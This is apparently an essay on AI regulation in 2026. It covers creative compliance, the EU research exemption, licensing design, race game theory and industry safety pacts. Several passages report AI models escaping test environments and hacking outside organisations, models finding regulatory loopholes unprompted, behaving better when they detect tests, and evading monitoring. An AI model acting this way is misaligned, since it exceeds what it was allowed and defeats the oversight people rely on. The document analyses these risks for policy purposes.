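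If a court counted one violation per model, OpenAI's maximum penalty over the tiers would be $3 million. No court has ruled on either allegation. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. When the California Department of Justice announced its subpoena in September, it said it was investigating incidents involving OpenAI's models and monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly. It did not mention the tiers.

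### Evading rules, principles and outcomes

A legislature could choose the wording itself instead of leaving it to developers. It could write a precise rule, a broad principle or a required outcome, but a company in a hurry to launch would look for a different way to get around each.

| Wording | Example | How a developer might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rule | Test every new model for 14 days | Run an easy test for 14 days, or call the model an update |
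| Broad principle | Test every new model adequately | Argue that three days were adequate |
| Required outcome | Release no model that helps someone make a biological weapon | Conceal the harm, or deny that the model contributed to it |

Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, uses the term *creative compliance* for obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, is a famous example. Accounting rules let a company keep a separate entity's debts off its own books if outsiders supplied at least 3% of the entity's capital. Enron set up entities to meet that threshold, though some fell short of it. AI regulation already has examples too. In 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded certain limits, including one on how fast they exchange data. Nvidia designed versions that exchanged data more slowly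 and sold them lawfully until the government changed the rule a year later.

California's legislators anticipated some of these tricks, so fine-tuning and affiliates' revenue both count towards SB 53's thresholds. But the revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company could pass $500 million and still release models for months without the duties of a large developer.

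A principle that requires adequate testing is harder to design around, since an easy test isn't adequate however long it lasts. But the company will argue about what "adequate" means, and it knows more about its model than the official who has to prove it wrong. McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, writing about accounting in 1991, also doubted that principles would stay broad, because companies ask for detailed guidance on how to comply and then treat it as a new set of rules to get round.

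*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless recommends that governments start mainly with principles and add more rules later. Precise rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The recommendation assumes that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's practices are good enough. It also assumes that developers' interests differ from the public's, so it includes close supervision by regulators and outsiders. SB 53 gets its precise rules from the companies, which have the necessary expertise, but it does not require outside audits. If no one judges whether those rules are good enough, a developer can satisfy the law by faithfully following a weak framework.

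Requiring an outcome avoids arguments about the method. The company could test for three days or thirty, as long as its model didn't help anyone make a weapon. But a regulator may not learn that the company has failed until people have died. Duties to achieve an outcome also tend to become duties to take reasonable steps. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to mitigate systemic risks, but they can rely on an official code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The code largely consists of commitments to adopt a framework, assess models against it and document the results. A provider may then defend itself by showing that it followed the process, even if the process didn't prevent harm.

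There is good reason for this softening, because a developer can't guarantee what a model will do in every circumstance, and a duty that nobody could fulfil would be unfair. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that legal responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on what its user could have foreseen and what precautions they took. But the more a regulator's guidance describes the right process, the more closely an outcome duty resembles SB 53.

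### Finding and closing loopholes

Tax authorities have the most experience of creative compliance, and many have a *general anti-avoidance rule* that applies even if a scheme obeys every specific provision. Britain's rule, in force since 2013, lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". An AI statute could similarly require courts to ignore any step that a developer took mainly to escape a duty, such as describing a new model as a minor update.

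This would probably work less well for AI than for tax. If a tax scheme fails, the authority can collect the money it would have received, whereas a court can't undo the release of a dangerous model. An honest company that trims a model to save computing costs might also be unsure whether a judge would later call the change avoidance. Courts are reluctant to impose penalties under a clause that gives so little warning.

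AI may also make loopholes much easier to find. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues gave language models targets to pursue in simulations governed by real past regulations. Nobody asked the models to look for loopholes, but they rediscovered about 61% of the known ones and found some new ones. When the researchers closed a loophole, the models adapted it to avoid the new wording. These results came from Qwen3-30B, a small model by 2026 standards.

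Legislators could run the same search on a bill before passing it. But a developer can keep searching every day after the law takes effect, often with a newer model than the legislature had, and it needs only one loophole. California's Department of Technology will review the statute's main definitions once a year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes. New York's new office can respond faster because it can make rules itself.

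### The European exemption for research

A company can lawfully avoid a rule if an exemption covers its work. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before anyone puts it on the market or into service, so laboratories don't have to treat every experiment as a product. In 2026 the exclusion raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test.

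*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. The office asked leading developers, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models can't break out of. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such testing outside the Act's scope.

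The plain wording of the exemption supports the companies, at least for a model that wasn't yet on sale. The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. Including "development" would add very little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were real. The companies could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and that nobody intended the break-in.

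The Commission's argument from Article 55 looks stronger than its argument about real-world testing. If the Commission loses, a developer could keep its most powerful model in "testing" for months while using it for valuable work internally. The exemption wouldn't help the company that launches on Friday, though, because its model would then be on the market and subject to the duty to evaluate.

SB 53 has no general exemption for research, and a developer's framework has to address internal use. But giving outsiders a model mainly so they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't require a transparency report. A developer might be tempted to avoid the report by describing a large trial with paying customers as an evaluation.

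### Approval before release

None of the four frontier laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The company decides when to launch, and the state may penalise it later. Under an approval system, the company would have to persuade a regulator first. This difference matters most when nobody knows whether the model is safe, as on the third day of the test, because a company that needs approval can't launch until someone resolves the doubt.

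Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, think that supervision after the event becomes ineffective when AI acts autonomously, because people can't foresee or control what it will do. They mainly discuss businesses that use AI, such as banks, but the point applies at least as strongly to developers whose mistakes could be catastrophic.

Several options lie between penalties and full approval. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes one of them, a national register of frontier models. A developer would have to tell the government, in confidence, how it trained the model, what tests it ran and what it knows about the risks, but would not have to meet any safety standard or run any particular test. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, or face penalties themselves. If one developer disclosed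 a danger that others had not yet tested for, the government could suspend registrations, and customers would have to stop using the models. Illinois and New York will register large developers instead of individual models.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a different approach, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. A federal body called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models. It could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought the plan reasonable and saw openness as a protection against testing gradually turning into a licensing system.

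| System | What the company can no longer decide | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Whether to have a framework and follow it | What the framework contains, and when to launch |
| Hadfield's register | Whether the government knows about the model | When to launch, unless the government suspends the registration |
| OpenAI's proposal | Whether the government tests the model | Whether to accept the recommendations, and when to launch |
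| Approval | Whether and when to launch | What to build and submit |

A government can sometimes stop a model without a licensing law, as the United States did in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic.

A regulator can mistakenly approve a dangerous model or hold back a safe one, and it has more reason to fear the first mistake. When officials approve a harmful drug, for example, the victims know whom to blame, but patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it could have saved them. Officials may therefore be too cautious, whereas a company about to release a model is likely to be too lax.

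Delay can also be expensive. The company expected to gain $80 million by launching eleven days early. At the same daily rate, a 60-day review would cost it about $436 million. But much of that gain came from launching before its rival, and a review that delayed both companies would remove most of it. Delay would do more serious harm to users such as the hospitals under attack, so a sensible system would allow limited releases in an emergency. It would also need a fair way to decide whose model to review first, because the order of review would otherwise determine which company launches first.

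Approval before release would also leave companies free to run their own tests, which can themselves be dangerous. Engadget reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and that Anthropic's models escaped from their test environments and got into three outside organisations. To prevent such incidents, a regulator would have to approve powerful models before companies used them internally, which would involve it in their daily research. It would also need enough experts to check the developer's results instead of just reading them.

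### Licences that only compliant companies want

A regulator might avoid some of this work by offering terms that only compliant companies would accept. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, worked out mathematically when this is possible. In their model, the regulator can see only an AI system's test results, which vary by chance. A company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may charge depending on the results. The licences succeed if no non-compliant company can expect to earn back more than its fee and every compliant company can find a licence on which it expects a profit.

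Suppose that a model must refuse more than 95% of dangerous requests about biology. The fee is $95 million. The licence lets the company earn $100 million if its model refuses one request that the regulator picks at random, and nothing if it doesn't. A company whose model refuses 90% of such requests expects to earn $90 million, so it stays out. A company whose model refuses 98% expects $98 million, so it enters. The regulator doesn't have to know which company is which. (A real scheme would use many requests, so that a good company wouldn't lose everything through one piece of bad luck.)

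Singh and colleagues proved that suitable licences exist if and only if the non-compliant test-result distributions form a closed, convex set, which mathematicians call a *credal set*. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so a model that refuses exactly 95% has to count as non-compliant. Its expected earnings equal its fee, so there is no gain from entering. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

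An ordinary safety checklist can fail the convexity condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 95% of dangerous biology requests and more than 95% of dangerous hacking requests. Model A refuses all the biology requests but only 92% of the hacking ones, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. If the company sends each request to A or B at random, the combination refuses 96% of both kinds and passes, even though neither model has improved.

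No licence can solve this problem. The mixture's expected earnings are the average of A's and B's, so if neither A nor B can recover the fee, the mixture can't either. The regulator can't ban the mixture without also banning a single model that honestly refuses 96% of both kinds, because the two produce the same results. It must either let in some companies that should stay out or keep out some that comply.

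Singh and colleagues suggest that a cautious regulator could treat every possible mixture of failing models as non-compliant. In this example, it would require the two percentages to add up to more than 195. A model that scored 98% on both tests would pass with 196. Models A and B and their mixture would all fail with 192, but so would the honest model that scored 96% on both, even though it is compliant.

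The result is useful for drafting, since requirements for frontier models are likely to cover several dangers at once. But the licences only change what companies expect to earn and don't physically stop anyone from releasing a model. They also rely on companies being rational and, in the basic version, knowing how good their own models are. A developer that wrongly believed its model refused 98% of dangerous requests would pay the fee and enter. The tests also have to reveal how the model behaves in ordinary use, which they won't if it behaves better when it detects a test. The paper's experiments concern fairness and models that rely on misleading cues, not rare catastrophes.

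The model also assumes that what one company gains doesn't depend on what its rivals do. The start-up discussed earlier expects the leading AI company to be worth $300 billion and the rest to fail. If its AI model refuses only 90% of dangerous biology requests, it expects to lose $5 million on the licence. It would accept that loss if being on the market raised its chance of winning by 0.002 percentage points, which would be worth $6 million.

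## Competitors who comply only if others do

If a regulation requires an AI company to wait before launching a model, the company's gain from launching anyway and the penalty needed to deter it both depend on what its rival does. A smaller penalty may be enough if the company expects its rival to wait too, but the company would then have to trust a competitor that is trying to beat it.

### A game with two thresholds

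Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to finish a required test without knowing the other's decision. A developer that breaks the rule *defects*. The table shows each developer's overall result, with A's first.

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, −1 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −1 by complying and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in either case, and so does B, so both defect and get 1, when both would get 3 by complying. Greenberg used this prisoner's dilemma as an example.

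Now suppose that a defector faces an expected penalty of 1.5 (the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it). If B complies, A gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 by defecting, which is less than the 3 it gets by complying. If B defects, A gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 by defecting, which is better than the −1 it gets by complying. So A should do whatever it expects B to do. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. Two companies that trust each other will both comply and get 3 each, but two that don't will both defect and get −0.5 each, which is less than the 1 they would get if there were no penalty.

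Defecting gains a company 1 if its rival complies and 2 if its rival defects, so the expected penalty has two thresholds:

| Expected penalty | Best choice if the rival complies | Best choice if the rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Defect | Defect |
| Between 1 and 2 | Comply | Defect |
| Above 2 | Comply | Comply |

Trust matters only in the middle range. Let q be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will comply, and let E be the expected penalty. Complying is worth 3q − (1 − q), or 4q − 1. Defecting is worth 4q + (1 − q) − E, or 3q + 1 − E. Complying is better when

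q > 2 − E

With a penalty of 1.5, A complies if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to comply. The likelihood must exceed 80% with a penalty of 1.2, but only 20% with a penalty of 1.8. A regulator that can't raise its fines can therefore try to raise q, for instance by publicly confirming which developers have finished their tests. But this works only if the penalty is above the lower threshold. California's $1 million cap is far below that threshold for a developer that would gain $80 million by launching before a compliant rival, unless the developer also fears other losses.

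Trust is harder to maintain when there are more companies. Suppose there are six developers, and one early launch is enough to make the other five want to launch early too. With a penalty of 1.5, each developer will comply only if it thinks there is a more than 50% chance that all five rivals will comply. If the rivals decide independently, each one has to be at least 87% likely to comply. With a penalty of 1.2, the figure is almost 96%. One developer with a reputation for cutting corners could make the rest launch early.

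The middle range exists because, with these numbers, a company loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead. If a company that complied alone got 0.5 rather than −1, defecting would gain it only 0.5 if its rival defected, but still 1 if its rival complied. With a penalty of 0.75, one company would then launch early and the other would do best to wait. The original numbers seem closer to how frontier developers see their position, at least if they expect the leading company to take most of the market.

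Developers also play this game repeatedly, because they release new models every few months. A company could punish a rival's early launch by launching early itself from then on. The rival would then get 4 once and 1 in every later round if it defected, but 3 in every round if it complied. Even without a legal penalty, complying is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one in three. But a company can't punish a breach it doesn't notice, and outsiders rarely see a skipped test. A company that expects the next model to decide the race also has no reason to fear punishment in later rounds.

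### What race models add

Much of the formal work on AI races starts from "Racing to the Precipice" (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which companies choose how careful to be instead of either complying or defecting. In their model, as described in "Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause" (2021), each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

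Suppose that two companies have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. If both are perfectly safe, the stronger one leads by 0.1. The weaker one can overtake it by cutting its safety to just below 0.9, and the stronger one can then cut its own safety to regain the lead. If losing is worth nothing to either, the weaker company would rather win with almost no safety than lose. The stronger one can stay ahead only by cutting its safety to about 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.6, it could have kept its safety at 0.6. If each company instead valued a safe victory by its rival half as much as its own, the stronger one could keep its safety at 0.2 even with a lead of 0.1.

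Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as companies learn more about one another's capabilities. In the assurance game, by contrast, it helps companies to learn that their rivals are complying. A disclosure law can have either effect, depending on what it makes companies reveal. News that a rival has finished its tests is reassuring, but news that the rival's model is almost as good as its own may tempt a company to hurry. The transparency reports that developers publish with their models contain some of both kinds of information.

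A later model, in *To regulate or not* (2019), assumes that safe developers bear an extra cost and move more slowly, so the length of the race matters. If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, they finish a 12-step race when safe ones have completed eight steps. The basic version assumes that only the unsafe developer suffers from the risks it takes, so it is a poor guide to disasters that would hurt everyone.

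*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which companies race however bad the catastrophe would be, because coming first brings a large advantage and everyone shares the damage. If, for example, a rival is certain to launch an equally dangerous model on Friday, and a second launch would add no further risk, a company faces the same danger whether it launches or waits, so the danger doesn't affect its decision.

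That argument fails if two dangerous models are riskier than one, or if the rival would wait for a company that waited. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that people who favour racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, but denies that racing is in a competitor's own interest. One reason it gives is that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a company that defects hoping for a payoff of 4 will often get 1, because its rival defects too. Whether racing has this effect depends on how particular rivals react, which can't be determined from any of these game-theory models.

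### Restoring compliance after it has broken down

In the two-company game, an expected penalty just above 1 is enough to keep both companies compliant if each expects the other to comply. Once each expects the other to defect, restoring compliance requires a penalty above 2.

Polyak and Zdyrski (2026), in *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?*, found a much smaller difference of this kind in a model of the pharmaceutical industry, where companies also gain by reaching the market first. In the model, firms, regulators and the public gradually switch to behaviour that has been successful. Polyak and Zdyrski varied a subsidy for compliant firms and measured compliance after 150 time units, each roughly a year. When 95% of firms complied at the start, compliance passed 90% with a subsidy of 0.325. When only 5% did, passing 90% took a subsidy of 0.35, about 8% more.

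The difference arises because compliance recovers slowly when hardly any firms comply, so restoring it in the same time takes a larger subsidy. This result comes from a simulation of a subsidy, not a fine, and Polyak and Zdyrski fitted their model to eight observations of indices they had built themselves. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 8% to AI. But the two-company game and the simulation both suggest that regulators should enforce a rule early, while most developers still expect one another to follow it.

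### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can make its own safety commitments depend on what its rivals do. In the April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risks really had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards "more protective".

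The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. But on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update as the framework behind Astra's cybersecurity rating.

The best defence of the clause is that a safeguard may achieve little once a rival has released an equally dangerous model without it. Anyone who wants help with a cyberattack can use the rival's model, while the careful company still bears the expense, which can be large. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026 adds about 20% to its computing costs. A company that publishes its conditions is also more honest than one that promises to keep its safeguards whatever rivals do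 and later drops them.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. The Decoder noted that the clause followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The clause is weak because OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, and would do so just when a rival's launch had put it under pressure. The check on overall risk is also easier to pass after a careless rival has made the world more dangerous, because OpenAI's own contribution looks small by comparison.

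If two companies both kept a promise to stay more protective than their rival, neither could relax its safeguards below the other's, which would prevent one kind of spiral. But a single company that had made no such promise could still pull everyone else down to just above its own level. SB 53 wouldn't necessarily stop this, since it makes developers follow the frameworks they write, and a developer could include a clause in its framework that lets it relax its safeguards if rivals do.

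In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. The blogger called it a pledge that would never have to be kept. Even if each of five rivals were 80% likely to join and decided independently, the chance of all five joining would be only about a third.

Anthropic has since acted without waiting for the others. In November it said it had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making its successors more capable. These steps are evidence that a developer may slow down alone. But as the same blogger points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so rivals have only its word that it gave anything up.

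### The White House Accord

A joint commitment could reassure several companies at once that the others will comply. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

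The companies later agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review their compliance.

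The Accord has no penalty, so it doesn't change the numbers in the two-company game. It could still help where a law or the fear of lawsuits already puts the expected penalty in the middle range, by making each company more confident that the others will comply. Its dates are useful here because a missed deadline is easy to spot.

The Accord gives rivals much less information about what happens after the deadlines. Each company's auditor reports to that company's own board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor and no single method of testing, so two companies could both pass their audits after very different amounts of work. The Accord also sets no minimum length for a safety test, so the company in the example could hire its auditor, convene its committee and still launch on Friday. Some possible competitors never joined. Microsoft's chief executive,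 Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed a stronger form of reassurance two weeks earlier. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan, in which outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it follows its stated practices. An evaluator in the launch meeting would know that the test had stopped on day three. That would help rivals only if the evaluator could tell someone outside the company, and rivals might not believe an evaluator the company paid. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying one firm, Accenture, $1 billion over five years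 for this work.

### Shared limits on capability

OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on how capable their models may become. On November 22 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that developers would not cross until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He wanted to base them partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly for shared standards.

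OpenAI described its position much as a player in an assurance game might. It had paused work on its most capable models, putting itself at some competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Shared limits would let careful companies keep developing their models without falling behind because of their caution. But OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits. Pachocki, its chief scientist, did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

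Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures for pretraining loss, which contains the same information as perplexity. His main objection is that loss depends only on pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, to make it much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures for four OpenAI models:

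| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also fears the rule would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of unintended model behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

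A developer could also evade a limit on pre-training perplexity by cheating. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write that it is surely possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear to be within the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down, and they consider a numerical limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

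Kaplan would add measures of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Using several measures would make a breach harder to hide, but it would also give a company more chances to dispute whether it had committed one. If Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right, comparing figures might even make the race more dangerous, because companies would see how close their rivals are.

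Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to delay or limit their products can look like a cartel. The American Conservative makes that accusation against Amodei's plan and argues that the resulting rules would burden newcomers most. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, by three lawyers (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026), advises developers on the problem. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. He prefers regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A company that delays a product because a statute requires it to is also not conspiring with anyone.

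### Rivals beyond the law's reach

A company can't rely on a statute to make a rival comply if the statute doesn't govern that rival. Suppose B is in another country and faces no penalty, so A expects it to defect. If A's expected penalty is 1.5, A will defect too. If the penalty is above 2, A will comply, but A then gets −1 while B gets 4, which gives A a strong reason to lobby against the law or leave.

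When American developers worry about competitors who won't comply, they usually have China in mind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about seven months behind on average, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. Much of that learning comes from *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would also wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. The article concludes that the United States could regulate alone without losing its lead.

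The estimate of how much Chinese developers gain from American work is based on little evidence, and Chinese developers seem closest to American ones in writing software, where they have probably learned most from American models. Still, eleven days is only about a twentieth of a seven-month lead, and a company can work on its next model while it finishes testing the current one. Chinese competition is therefore a weak reason for the leading American developers to skip a two-week test, though a better one for a company whose models are only slightly ahead of the best Chinese ones.

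An international agreement could in principle bind the United States and China to the same rule, but neither government seems eager. Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

A company could instead move to a country with weaker rules, but laws that apply to sales would still bind it. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based, so a Chinese company selling there has the same duties as an American one. Collecting a fine would be harder if the company had no assets in Europe. Moving would be more useful to a company that wanted to avoid rules about training or internal use, because it could do that work abroad and sell the finished model later.

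The company could escape a law on sales only by leaving the market. Suppose it has annual sales of $20 billion, makes a fifth of them in one market, and releases five models a year. If each eleven-day wait cost it $80 million, complying would cost $400 million a year. Leaving would cost $4 billion in sales, or $800 million in profit at a 20% margin, so the company should stay. If the market were only a quarter as large, leaving would cost $200 million in profit, and the company might go. A large market can therefore impose stricter rules than a small one.

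Threats to leave aren't always serious. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, and within days he said it had no plans to leave. But companies have withheld particular products. In 2024 Meta kept some of its Llama models out of the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation.

They can also delay a release in one market, as Google did in 2023 when it launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about four months after the US. If the testing rule applied only to sales in Europe, the company could launch everywhere else on Friday and in Europe eleven days later, which would cost it far less than leaving the European market. The delay would protect European customers from the model's ordinary faults, but not from a pathogen made with the model's help in another country.

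## Whether the authorities will enforce

A company that expects officials to learn about its unfinished test may still launch on Friday if it doubts that they will act. Officials, like the company, have reasons on both sides of their decision.

### A threat that is expensive to carry out

Suppose an attorney general has proof that the test stopped on the third day. A lawsuit would cost the state $10 million in lawyers, experts and neglected cases, and SB 53 would bring in at most $1 million for the violation. The model is already on sale, so suing can't prevent the early launch. On this case alone, the state would lose at least $9 million by suing. The company can work this out before it launches, and may then ignore any warning the attorney general gives.

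Economists call this a *commitment problem*. Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who make threats hope never to carry them out, so a threat works only if its target believes they would do so even after it had failed to deter. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) gave the example of a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain and says it won't build flood defences there. People who expect the government to relent once families have moved in will build anyway. A regulator that threatens to withdraw an untested model is in a similar position once hospitals depend on that model.

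Suing can be worthwhile if it deters other developers. If suing this company prevents three later breaches that would each do $5 million of harm, the state comes out $6 million ahead. But this is a reason to sue only if more launches are coming and the attorney general cares about what happens after she leaves office.

If a company doubts that the authorities will act on a breach, the penalty it expects falls, just as it does when breaches are hard to detect. For the company with a turnover of $20 billion, skipping the test is worthwhile only if the chance of the maximum EU fine is below about 13%. If the Commission detects half of such breaches and wins 80% of the cases it brings, the company will comply only if it thinks the Commission will act on at least a third of the breaches it detects.

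### Why officials might hold back

California's government has a lot to lose if its AI companies do badly, and officials can see that without the companies threatening anyone. An August report put AI-related venture capital in the state at $366 billion for 2026, about 90% of all American venture capital, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit of billions into a surplus.

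National governments are also customers of the companies. In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A government that uses a model to find flaws in its own software will hesitate to order the developer to withdraw it.

Enforcement also requires people who understand the models. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, report that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. Such people are scarce, and developers want them too. Of the 18 writers and advisers behind Ziosi's report on how to implement SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's Office of Emergency Services. Officials who might later want a job at a developer have a reason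 not to antagonize it, though these moves don't show that anyone softened their advice.

A regulator is *captured* when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. In California, the clearest signs of industry influence come from the drafting of SB 53, before there was anything to enforce. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removing a provision that would have let the attorney general issue regulations. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) says the law was weakened because of lobbying by the technology industry. Lobbying over a bill isn't capture of the enforcer, but it left Attorney General Rob Bonta with fewer tools.

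The European Commission has to worry about retaliation from the US government. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and that action against Anthropic and OpenAI could increase the tension. The Commission opened a case against Elon Musk's social network X in December 2023 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and fined the company €120 million two years later. Within weeks, the US government barred five Europeans from the country, including the former commissioner Thierry Breton, who had championed that law. The prospect of retaliation didn't prevent the fine, but the Commission now knows that the threat is real.

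### What makes action more likely

A government can reduce the commitment problem by letting someone who wouldn't bear all the harm from carrying out the threat decide whether to enforce. Many countries leave interest rates to an independent central bank for a similar reason. California's voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a governor worried about the budget can't order Bonta to drop a case. An elected official may even gain votes by suing an unpopular company. The Commission is less insulated, because it both enforces the AI Act and negotiates the EU's trade agreements.

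Statutory reporting deadlines can help show when authorities aren't acting. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to report every year, from January 1, 2027, on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general to report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. A legislator could compare the number of incidents with the number of lawsuits. But both reports will combine cases and leave out names, so readers won't know which companies the state chose not to pursue. SB 53 also doesn't set a deadline for the attorney general to sue or explain why not.

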